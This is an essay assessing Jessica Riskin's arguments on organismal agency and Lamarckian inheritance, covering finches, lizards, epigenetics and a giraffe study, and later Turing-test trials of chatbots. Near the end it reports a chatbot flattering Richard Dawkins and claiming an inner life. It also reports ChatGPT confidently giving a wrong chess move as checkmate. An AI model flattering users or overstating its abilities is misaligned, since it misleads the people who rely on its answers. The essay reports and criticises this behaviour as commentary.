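Peter and Rosemary Grant, biologists at Princeton, studied the finches of Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos, for forty years, beginning in 1973. Their best-known result is a clear case of selection by the external environment. In 1977 a drought killed about 85 per cent of the medium ground finches. Birds with deep beaks survived at a higher rate because they could crack the large, hard seeds that remained, and the next generation had deeper beaks on average.

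Riskin relies on a different part of the Grants' work, about how species separate. She told Carroll that populations of finches stopped mating with each other long before they lost the ability to have offspring together. The clearest example began in 1981, when an unusually large male arrived on the island. Sangeet Lamichhaney and colleagues, including the Grants, sequenced his genome and reported in *Science* in 2018 that he had come from Española, more than 100 kilometres away. He bred with a local finch. From the second generation on, his descendants bred only with one another, probably because they were bigger than the local birds and sang a different song.

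Here behaviour determines which birds' genes mix. Young male finches also learn their song, usually from their fathers, so the song is an acquired characteristic that passes from one generation to the next. Neo-Darwinists never denied this kind of inheritance. Dawkins devoted a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* to it and there coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation.

An essay on the blog Maximus and Me (2026) gives bigger examples. Groups of orcas learn to hunt different prey, and this may be splitting them into several species. Dairy farming favoured people with a genetic variant that helps adults to digest milk. The essay concludes that adaptive evolution can't work through genes alone. Dawkins could answer that the milk variant is itself genetic, and that although culture changed the conditions, the variant spread because its carriers left more children. Both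 sides can agree on what happened to the farmers and still disagree about which parts of it to call evolution.

Riskin's other example comes from Martha Muñoz, a biologist at Yale who studies *Anolis* lizards on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola. Some live at nearly 3,000 metres in the mountains of the Dominican Republic. In *The American Naturalist* (2018), Muñoz and Jonathan Losos reported that the mountain lizards had moved onto boulders, where they bask in the sun. Basking keeps them about as warm during the day as lowland lizards, so there has been little selection on how they cope with heat. But living on boulders has brought new selection on their skulls and limbs. The mountain lizards have flatter heads and shorter hind legs, which help them hide in crevices.

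Riskin told Carroll that the lizards did this "instead of evolving cold tolerance", but Muñoz's own earlier work contradicts that. In *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* (2014), she and her colleagues reported that cold tolerance in this group had evolved considerably faster than heat tolerance. Basking can warm a lizard on a cold morning but not at night.

With that correction, the lizards are Riskin's best evidence that behaviour can come first in evolution. They are not evidence that acquired characteristics are inherited, since nothing in Muñoz's work suggests that a lizard has flatter young because it spent its life squeezing into cracks. The simpler explanation is that flat-headed lizards escaped predators more often and left more young.

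### Niche construction and the Baldwin effect

Niche construction is biologists' term for organisms altering their surroundings and so altering the selection that acts on them and their descendants. In a 2003 book, John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland (now Lala) and Marcus Feldman discuss earthworms, whose kidneys are better suited to fresh water than to dry land. Earthworms survive on land partly because their burrowing, mucus and droppings help them draw water from the soil. Later generations inherit the improved soil. Feldman and Lala also support the extended evolutionary synthesis, a proposal to give development, behaviour, ecology and culture a larger role in evolutionary theory than the modern synthesis gave them.

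Coyne agrees that organisms can promote their own further evolution through behaviour, but he denies that this corrects standard theory. On Why Evolution Is True, he points out that his doctoral adviser, Richard Lewontin, brought the idea into evolutionary biology, and that Darwin had implied it in his book on earthworms. Coyne also says Lamarck had nothing to do with it. That is a little harsh, since Lamarck thought that living things make much of the world around them. But Lamarck had no theory of selection, so he could not have said that organisms change the selection they undergo.

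Dawkins accepted such examples, but in *The Extended Phenotype* he treated a beaver's dam as an effect of beaver genes, like the animal's teeth or tail. In a 2004 article, "Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended", he objected that the term "niche construction" lumps together two different things. Selection shaped dam-building because better dams helped the genes of the beavers that built them. Other organisms change their surroundings only as a by-product of living, which Dawkins wanted to call "niche changing".

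This matters for Riskin because many of her examples are by-products. In the Nautilus essay she notes that living things supplied the free oxygen in the atmosphere, made the limestone of the Alps and the Rockies, and were responsible for most of the Earth's mineral species. These changes greatly affected later evolution, whether or not they helped the organisms that caused them. But volcanoes have changed the atmosphere too, and nobody thinks they have agency. Showing that bacteria changed the course of evolution does not therefore show that they are agents in any sense that volcanoes are not.

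Beavers are a more promising example of agency because they seem to be trying to achieve something. But the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found that beavers would pile building material against a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water. Some of what looks like a plan to make a pond may be a much simpler response to a noise. This makes beavers' agency look more reducible to simpler processes, though it doesn't show that they lack agency.

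The Baldwin effect is named after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896 as "organic selection". Animals that can learn a useful trick survive long enough for selection to favour genes that make the trick easier to learn, or even innate. Riskin, quoted in Skeptic, says this makes organisms the "active conductors" of natural selection.

In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed how this could work with a computer model. Each simulated creature had 20 switches, and only one of the 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) possible settings was useful. If genes fixed all the switches, selection could not favour any creature over another until one was born with all 20 right. Hinton and Nowlan therefore let the genes leave some switches open, and each creature could try up to 1,000 random settings of these during its life. A creature with ten switches correctly fixed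 and ten open has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each try, and so a 62 per cent chance of succeeding during its life. With one more switch correctly fixed, it will usually succeed sooner, and in the model creatures that succeeded sooner had more offspring. Genes for correct settings therefore spread, even though no creature passed on what it had learned.

Dennett was delighted by this result and discussed the Baldwin effect in several books. In a 2003 essay he called it "a crane, not a skyhook", meaning that it speeds up natural selection and is also a product of natural selection. So Dennett and Riskin agree about what happens here, but Dennett would not have taken it as evidence for Lamarck. The model supports that view, because the offspring inherit only genes.

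### Epigenetic inheritance

Riskin's case for the inheritance of acquired characteristics depends on epigenetics. Epigenetic changes alter how a cell uses its genes without altering the DNA sequence. The best-studied kind is methylation, in which small chemical groups attach to the DNA and often turn nearby genes down or off. Diet, stress and exposure to chemicals can change methylation, and some of these changes seem to pass to the next generation.

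Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler (2014) reported a result in mammals that looks Lamarckian. They gave male mice mild electric shocks whenever the mice smelled acetophenone, which smells like cherries. The males' offspring and grand-offspring startled more strongly at the smell than other mice did, although they had never encountered it before. The part of their brains that detects the smell was also enlarged. The same enlargement appeared in young conceived by in vitro fertilisation, which could not have acquired it through contact with their fathers. The psychologist Gregory Francis doubted the result because the experiments had succeeded more often than they should have with such small samples.

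Mammalian embryos remove most epigenetic marks, which makes the marks hard to inherit. Stefanie Seisenberger and colleagues (2012) found that in the mouse cells that develop into eggs, methylation falls from roughly 70 per cent of the relevant sites to under 10 per cent. According to BBC Science Focus' *Aren't epigenetic effects evidence for Lamarckism?*, inherited epigenetic traits usually last two or three generations.

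Some researchers report longer-lasting effects. In 2005 Matthew Anway, Michael Skinner and colleagues injected pregnant rats with vinclozolin, a fungicide, and found low sperm counts in male descendants in all four generations they examined. The third and fourth generations matter most because the chemical never reached them. It reached the injected rats, their fetuses and the fetuses' own reproductive cells, which gave rise to the second generation. Toxicologists at BASF, which made the fungicide, gave it to rats by mouth and found no such effect.

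Coyne also objects that epigenetic changes acquired from the environment do not lead to adaptations, citing the Dutch famine of 1944–45, which left descendants with more disease. He goes too far if he means plants as well. In 2018 Brennan Baker, Lars Berg and Sonia Sultan grew parent plants of a common weed, *Polygonum persicaria*, in either sun or shade. They used five inbred lines, so seedlings within each line were genetically almost identical. Seedlings whose parents had grown in shade produced more leaf area when they too were in shade, which helps them catch light. When the researchers removed part of the DNA methylation, this advantage disappeared. So a useful acquired change can pass to offspring, at least for one generation in this plant.

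Riskin's criticism of Weismann also creates a problem for her argument here. She told Carroll that the Soviet biologist Trofim Lysenko was not really a Lamarckian, because he acted on wheat from outside, by exposing it to cold and moisture. By that standard, evidence from famine or fungicide cannot vindicate Lamarck either. The Panda's Thumb's *An unhappy birthday* (2026) makes the same point about epigenetics in general, arguing that Lamarck's mechanism depended on what the organism did, not on direct effects of the environment. The frightened mice come closer to Lamarck's mechanism, since learning is something an animal does.

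Lamarck also needed small changes to add up over thousands of generations, which they can't do if they fade. Suppose that stretching adds 1 millimetre to a giraffe's neck in each lifetime, and that the young inherit a fraction *r* of whatever extra length their parents had. The total gain approaches a limit of 1/(1 − *r*) millimetres, which is 2 millimetres if *r* is one half and 10 if *r* is 0.9. An extra metre would require *r* to be at least 0.999. Kevin Morris, in *Lamarck and the Missing Lnc*, suggests that certain RNA molecules might help an epigenetic change leave a permanent mark on the genome. That would solve the problem of fading if it happens often enough in eggs and sperm.

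In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins argues that even if acquired traits could be inherited, use and disuse could at best explain crude changes, such as bigger muscles. He thought this was the most serious problem with the idea. An eye needs a clear lens, but light passing through a lens does not make it clearer. Selection can favour any change that improves sight, including ones that use would never produce. Dawkins also thought that the body has no general way to write its changes back into the genes. He compared DNA to a recipe, and a cook can't tell from one extra crumb on the cake how to alter the recipe. Epigenetic marks are a partial exception to the second argument, but they don't answer the one about the eye.

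### The giraffe study

Riskin found that nobody had looked for epigenetic inheritance in giraffes, so she persuaded some biologists to start. The Giraffe Conservation Foundation in Namibia sent them cheek swabs from two species of giraffe and from okapis, the giraffe's much shorter-necked relatives. The biologists found epigenetic differences between all three. Riskin calls the work very preliminary. She told Carroll in 2026 that it was under review, and no journal appears to have published it yet.

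The same study seems to be in a public data archive under the title *Environmental Epigenetic Variation During Giraffe Speciation and Evolution* (2025). According to its abstract, the researchers compared the Angolan giraffe with the smaller, shorter-necked Kordofan giraffe and found many more differences in methylation than in single letters of DNA. They suggest that epigenetic changes caused by the environment helped the giraffes become separate species.

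The data cannot show that, because giraffes do not pass on their cheek cells, and a mark in a cheek may never have been in an egg or a sperm. The methylation differences may also result from genetic differences. *Admixture influences the genetic architecture of DNA methylation in a wild primate* (2026) reports a good test of this in Amboseli, Kenya, where yellow and anubis baboons interbreed. The hybrids live side by side but carry different mixtures of the two species' DNA. If the environment caused the methylation differences between the species, they should mostly disappear among neighbours. Across 9,544 sites where the species seemed to differ, the differences among the hybrids largely followed which species' DNA an animal had at the site (the correlation was about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match).

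The giraffe's neck also has a genetic explanation. *Giraffe genome sequence reveals clues to its unique morphology and physiology* (2016) identifies distinctive changes in giraffe genes, some of which regulate how the skeleton and heart develop. To support Lamarck, Riskin's colleagues would need to show that something giraffes do changes their reproductive cells, that their young have longer necks as a result, and that the change lasts. Comparing living species is a reasonable start, but it falls far short of showing this.

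### Whether agency makes any difference

Scialabba doubts that any findings could settle whether organisms have agency. He understands that Riskin includes the word "intrinsic" in her definition to distinguish a squirrel from a rock. But he says that a squirrel, too, acts only when something acts on it, and that everything is part of so many networks that it is hard to say what is inside and what is outside. If Riskin replied that believing in agency leads scientists to new questions, he would answer, "Fine, but where are they?" He thinks a world with agency would look and feel exactly like a world without it, and that Huxley may have had a point about "aquosity".

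Huxley's joke is funny because "aquosity" tells us nothing about water. Calling water a liquid, by contrast, makes chemists much better at predicting what it does, even though a single molecule is not liquid and liquidity can be explained in terms of molecules. Agency could be an empty term like aquosity or a useful one like liquidity. One way to find out is to see whether biologists who look for agency discover things that others miss.

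Work from Michael Levin's laboratory offers some evidence that organisms shape their own evolution. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin produced tadpoles with eyes, jaws and other parts of the face in the wrong places. As the tadpoles became frogs, these parts took unusual routes and mostly ended up where they belonged. If each part had simply moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the frogs' faces would have been scrambled. Thinking of a face as having a target shape leads to the kind of questions Scialabba asked for, such as how the tissue detects that the face is wrong and when it stops correcting it.

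In "Biological agency: a concept without a research program" (2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue that there is no evidence that thinking in terms of agency helps experimental biology. They think biologists can better explain goal-directed behaviour through complicated feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection. Engineers can build a thermostat, which also corrects errors, without a theory of agency.

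This objection counts strongly against treating agency as an extra cause, but it seems too harsh as a verdict on the research. The tadpoles' tissues may well work by feedback, but thinking about goals may still have been the quickest way to discover that. Samir Okasha's "The Concept of Agent in Biology" (2024) separates two reasons for calling organisms agents. Some biologists and philosophers want to say what makes organisms different from other biological things, while others find it useful to treat organisms as agents for understanding evolved behaviour. DiFrisco and Gawne's objection weakens the first project more than the second, which is close to Dennett's.

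Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh defended a more ambitious view in a 2022 article in *BioEssays*. They argue that genes alone cannot fully explain development, because the same genes can produce different bodies in different conditions, and that the missing part of the explanation is how organisms actively regulate their own development. Sultan's shaded plants fit this description. But selection could have produced the capacity to make bigger leaves in shade, so the experiment is consistent with both sides' views.

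Johannes Jaeger, Walsh and others come closest to arguing that agency is irreducible, in a 2024 paper in *Frontiers in Psychology*. They point out that an algorithm works on a problem somebody has already defined, whereas an organism has to work out which of the countless things around it matter. They conclude that agency is not a kind of computation. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that agency is a basic ingredient of nature, because they explain it by the way living things continually produce and maintain themselves.

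## The evidence from machines: automata, robots and chatbots

If Jaeger and Walsh are right that agency is not a kind of computation, no computer program is an agent, however cleverly it behaves. Active mechanism, by contrast, treats living things as machines, so it gives Riskin no obvious reason to say that an artificial machine could never be an agent.

### Clockwork birds and lumbering robots

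*The Restless Clock* begins with the mechanical figures that stood in European churches from the late Middle Ages, and later in palaces and gardens. Riskin calls these automata "responsive, spiritual, surprising, funny, bawdy, messy", and argues that people regarded machinery as lively until Descartes taught them to think of it as inert. She told Carroll about a visit to Salzburg, where gargoyles that stick out their tongues and a chair that grabs its sitter enthralled her small son.

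"Machine" has not always implied "passive". Riskin is convincing about how people saw these machines, but the machines could do less than they seemed to. One of her examples is a design by the French engineer Isaac de Caus for an owl and a flock of small birds. A water wheel turns a barrel studded with pegs, and the pegs open valves in a set of pipes. The small birds flutter and twitter until the owl swivels to face them, then freeze until it turns away. They seem afraid of the owl, but the same barrel drives all the birds, and the small ones would still freeze on schedule if somebody removed the owl.

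Some garden figures did react to visitors. Descartes describes a grotto where people stepped on hidden tiles and made a bathing Diana hide among the reeds. But the figure had only one response to one kind of push, and a heavy enough dog would have triggered it too.

Dawkins's use of the word "robot" shows how much the associations of machinery matter. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) called people and other animals "robot vehicles" and wrote that genes swarm inside "gigantic lumbering robots". Critics took him to mean that genes control everything we do. In a note to the 1989 edition, he asked the non-religious ones what they thought they were, "if not a robot, albeit a very complicated one?" Alan Jacobs, who dates the question to 2006, the year of a later edition, says in *Automata, Animal-Machines, and Us* that Dawkins was unwittingly echoing William Coward's argument for an Almighty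 maker.

The resemblance is weaker than Jacobs suggests, because Dawkins draws no such conclusion. In the same note, Dawkins complains that people wrongly imagine robots as rigid and stupid. He says robots can learn and be creative, and points out that the robots in Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which gave us the word, fall in love. Dawkins's robot is therefore quite close to Riskin's active machine.

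### Turing's questions, put to ChatGPT

Riskin gave her views on artificial intelligence in a 2023 essay for The New York Review of Books, *A Sort of Buzzing Inside My Head*. It starts from a 1950 paper by the English mathematician Alan Turing. Turing proposed a game, now called the Turing test, in which an examiner exchanges messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and each tries to convince the examiner that it is the person. He also made up snippets of conversation with an intelligent machine. In April 2023 Riskin put the questions from those snippets to ChatGPT, the chatbot made by OpenAI.

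| Question | Turing's imaginary machine | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge | Declined, saying it never could write poetry | Wrote 28 lines of verse, twice the length of a sonnet |
| Add 34957 to 70764 | 105621, after about 30 seconds (100 too low) | Correct, at once |
| Give the winning move in a simple chess position | Correct, after 15 seconds | Gave a wrong move and called it checkmate |
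| In "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", would "a spring day" do as well? | It wouldn't scan | "Certainly!", followed by a new poem |
| Would "a winter's day" do? | Nobody wants to be compared to one | "Certainly!", followed by another |
| Does Mr Pickwick remind you of Christmas? | In a way | In a way, though he has no particular connection with it |

The last answer is wrong, since Christmas is prominent in *The Pickwick Papers*. Riskin compares ChatGPT's replies to the phony books on a stage set, which look real until someone examines them closely. She says Turing's machine has charm and seems to be somebody.

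The comparison between ChatGPT's answers and Turing's was uneven, as Riskin acknowledges, because Turing wrote both sides of his dialogues. But she didn't put the questions to any ordinary person, and many people would not have noticed that "a spring day" spoils the metre. ChatGPT also wasn't imitating a human. It introduced itself as an AI language model and treated a question about Shakespeare as a request for a rewrite, as one might expect of a program trained to be obliging. The chess answer is better evidence for Riskin's view. Someone who couldn't play would probably say so, whereas ChatGPT announced checkmate and became less and less coherent when she pointed out the mistake.

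Her trial is also out of date. Dawkins (2026), in *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry*, put the Forth Bridge question to Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. In a couple of seconds, Claude wrote what Dawkins considered a fine sonnet. It then wrote versions in Scots and Gaelic and imitated several poets, including the famously bad William McGonagall. Dawkins may be easier to please than Riskin, but Claude's ability to imitate McGonagall's bad verse shows that chatbots have improved since 2023.

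Riskin doubted that most people who said chatbots had passed the Turing test had run the actual test, with a hidden human competitor and five minutes of determined questioning. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their examiners questioned a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Turing had predicted only that machines would fool examiners 30 per cent of the time.

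GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that instruction, its score fell to 36 per cent. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, scored 23 per cent, slightly better than the much more capable GPT-4o at 21 per cent. So the result depended heavily on manner. This is awkward for Riskin, because she was impressed largely by the manner of Turing's machine, and a paragraph of instructions can apparently supply much of that.

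Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is no such thing as *the* Turing test, only various tests like it. He takes from Dennett a distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, in which an expert tries to expose the machine. A program that does well in friendly conversation could still do badly under aggressive probing.

These systems now do more than converse. In 2026 someone can ask one to fix a bug in a large program, and it will often search the code, write a correction, test it and try something else if the test fails, working for hours without anyone directing the steps.

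### Is mind only in the eye of the observer?

Riskin thinks ChatGPT's hollowness follows from what the founders of artificial intelligence believed about minds. Turing proposed starting with an "unorganised machine" of simple connected parts and educating it. A "pleasure" signal would fix the parts in their current arrangement, and a "pain" signal would disrupt it. Modern neural networks descend from this idea. In a BBC discussion in 1952, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite objected that, to learn, a machine would need something like appetites or interests to direct its attention to what mattered. Turing replied that it could try combinations at random and let a teacher correct it.

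Turing also thought that a machine could look intelligent only to someone who didn't know all its rules, and that the same was true of a person. When asked what thinking was, he could say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". Riskin finds the same assumption among behaviourists and neo-Darwinists. She also finds it in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, where Ross Ashby compared belief in "real" intelligence to a child's belief in magic. She calls this assumption the "emptiness axiom".

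The quotation from Ashby supports Riskin's argument well, but Turing is a more doubtful case. In the 1950 paper he wrote that there was a mystery about consciousness, but that nobody had to solve it before finding out whether a machine could play his game. He left the inner life out of one investigation, as many scientists do without denying that they have an inner life.

Turing's friend Max Newman, who also took part in the BBC discussion, offered a comparison with the mosaics of Ravenna, which he said are only little coloured stones with cement in between when seen up close. Riskin takes this to mean that thought disappears into its mechanical parts. But a visitor who steps back will see the emperor Justinian holding a gold dish, and he is really in the mosaic, although no single stone is a picture of anything. This is Dennett's point about real patterns. A pattern can be visible only from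 a certain distance without being an illusion, but Riskin tends to treat the two as the same.

She does this with Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1980s Brooks's laboratory built Herbert, a robot that went into people's offices and took empty soda cans. One part of Herbert steered it until a can was in front of its arm. The arm received no signal that the can was there, but reached out whenever the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. No part contained a plan to take a can. Brooks said that intelligence was in the eye of the observer, and Riskin counts this as another denial that minds exist. Yet anyone who predicted that Herbert would try to take cans would usually have been right, so by Dennett's standard it was a very modest kind of agent.

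Brooks thought that his robots lacked something. By Riskin's own account, he expects that if machines ever become conscious, it will be through some unknown "new stuff" or "juice" that emerges as they evolve. This is much closer to her view than the emptiness axiom is.

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, is an even odder member of the group, since he spent much of his career arguing against the idea that a program could think. He imagined himself in a locked room with English instructions for answering questions in Chinese. People outside would think he understood Chinese, but he would understand none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, which he thought depended on the biochemistry of brains.

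Riskin objects that Searle also got rid of agency, because he wanted to reverse certain explanations. Her example is the tiny eye movements that people make while driving. Searle would say that these movements keep her view steady, but not that she makes them *in order to* keep it steady, and Riskin protests that this leaves her out. But the movements are a reflex, and drivers are not aware of making them. Searle was trying to stop psychologists from attributing unconscious rules to the brain. He thought that conscious intentions were real and moved people's arms, so his view allows that Riskin turns the steering wheel on purpose.

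### A latching of minds

Riskin concludes that chatbots like ChatGPT are not intelligent, whether or not they pass the Turing test, because they come from "an engineering program founded on the denial of intelligence". This is another argument from origins, and it is weaker than the one about Paley because people often make things they misunderstand. Brewers, for example, made beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive.

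Riskin has a better argument, which came from a conversation with some undergraduates. One of them wondered whether he, like ChatGPT, only derived patterns from his experiences and spat them out in a slightly different form. Riskin said no, because he was in there thinking, and "There's no 'I' in ChatGPT." The students asked how anyone could tell. She admits that it would be "just a dogmatic assertion" to say that ChatGPT can't be intelligent because it is a computer system and not a living thing. She says we recognise another mind by "a reciprocal engagement, a latching of minds". If people could have the kind of conversations with machines that Turing imagined, she thinks this "might be a compelling indication" of intelligence, though not a test of it.

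Riskin expected that such machines would be "fundamentally different" from generative AI. That prediction has held up poorly, because the chatbots of 2026 are still developed from neural networks trained to predict text, and they joke, object and change their minds in conversation much as Turing's machine did. She could accept this as the indication she asked for, or say that their conversation is still hollow. If she said that no conversation would be enough, she would need another reason for thinking that nobody is there.

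Dawkins's experience shows what can happen when someone relies on a feeling of engagement. In *Are you conscious?*, from February 2025, he told ChatGPT, "although I THINK you are not conscious, I FEEL that you are". By May 2026 he had largely come to believe what he felt. After nearly two days with Claude, which he renamed Claudia, he felt he had gained a friend. He worried about trying her patience and avoided telling her his doubts in case they hurt her feelings. When she responded to his unpublished novel with what he considered great subtlety, he told her, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

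Dawkins's mind seems to have latched here, if minds ever do. Riskin could reply that the engagement has to be reciprocal, but Dawkins could directly observe only his own half. For the other half he had Claudia's words, which are poor evidence. The Skeptic's *Richard Dawkins and AI* (2026) points out that a system trained on human writing will produce text about inner lives because humans write about theirs. Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which tends to reward flattery. Claudia told Dawkins that he had asked "possibly the most precisely formulated question anyone has ever asked" about the nature of her existence.

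Asked whether she experienced "before" as earlier than "after", the chatbot Claudia answered that she had read Dawkins's whole novel simultaneously, and perhaps contained time without experiencing it. Dawkins asked how a being capable of such a thought could be unconscious. Jerry Coyne, in *Dawkins* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026), also accepted her account, but took it as a reason to think she was not conscious. Both were too trusting, because her answer, though eloquent, was at best half true. A model of this kind does process the words of a prompt together, but it writes its reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before.

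Riskin has been more cautious than Dawkins about machines that charmed her. In Switzerland she saw a clockwork peasant, made in about 1890, who teaches his pig to hunt truffles. He raises a truffle to his nose, inhales, shakes his head and closes his eyes. Riskin found this "an irresistible display of sentience" and wrote that such machines seem to reduce consciousness to a combination of movements, but "of course, they don't." She could be sure because she knew how clockwork operates, and the peasant would go through the same motions without the pig.

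That is a sensible way to apply her criterion. Someone can start with the feeling that a mind is present and then check whether the mechanism could produce the display without one. This isn't dogmatic, because the check concerns a particular machine and doesn't rule out computers in general. The check is much harder with a chatbot, since nobody can fully explain how such a large network arrives at its answers. The feeling can also be absent when it ought to be present. Riskin observes that people have always declined to assume that other people think.

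### Dawkins's doubts and Dennett's warning

Dawkins had an evolutionary reason for taking Claudia seriously. If she can do everything an intelligent animal does without being conscious, he asked, what is consciousness for? He considered three answers. Consciousness might be a useless by-product, like the whistle on a steam engine, as T. H. Huxley had suggested. It might be needed to make pain hurt so much that an animal can't ignore it. Or there might be two ways of being competent, one conscious and one not.

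The second answer gives a reason why animals would need consciousness and a chatbot might not, because a chatbot has no body to keep away from bees and hot embers. The third undermines his case, because if unconscious competence is possible, Claudia's competence doesn't show that she is conscious.

Dawkins has since retreated from his claim that Claude is conscious. In *Dawkins's leap of faith*, an interview published in November 2026, Hoskin asked whether he still believed it. "I don't know," he said. "I perhaps foolishly stuck my neck out." But he still asked people who think that some future machine could be conscious, though today's are not, what that machine could do to convince them that Claude isn't already doing. Riskin's essay doesn't have a good answer, because she offers conversation as the indication of consciousness, and conversation is what Claude is best at.

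Riskin disagrees with Dawkins about machines less directly than it seems, because he was writing about consciousness and she was writing about intelligence and personhood. Her definition of agency doesn't require consciousness, so a machine could be an agent without having an "I". It would be strange if a compass needle qualified and a program that spends an afternoon repairing software did not. Riskin might object that the program acts only because somebody gave it a task, but her asparagus fern also depends on something outside itself, since it needs light and water to start growing.

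Dennett had less difficulty with machine agency. He was happy to say that a chess computer wants to protect its queen, because assuming so predicts its moves, and in the 1990s he joined Brooks's team in building a humanoid robot called Cog. In *Dawkins convinced by the ghosts in the machine*, Brown (2026) remembers Dennett predicting in 2004 that people would one day say, "Of course computers are conscious. They're good company", and that this would settle the question.

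Dennett was alarmed by chatbots that could pass for people. In "The Problem with Counterfeit People", published in *The Atlantic* in May 2023, he argued that companies should not be free to pass off machines as people, just as forgers are not free to pass off false banknotes. He wanted the law to make companies mark their products so that anyone could tell they were machines. This was consistent with his view that machines can be agents. A chatbot can be a real agent without being a real person, just as a forged note is a real object that can buy groceries, even though it isn't real money.

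Dennett had explained part of the difference in "What Can We Do?" (2019). A program that its owners can copy and restore has much less to lose by breaking a promise than a person does, so nobody has the same reason to trust its word. This doesn't depend on what the machine is made of, and Dennett didn't think a conscious robot was impossible, but he thought we would do better to build intelligent tools.

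In the 2023 article Dennett also warned that people, including experts, find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly to them. Riskin calls much the same response a latching of minds. She relies on it to recognise intelligence, whereas Dennett thought it was the weakness that makers of counterfeit people would exploit.
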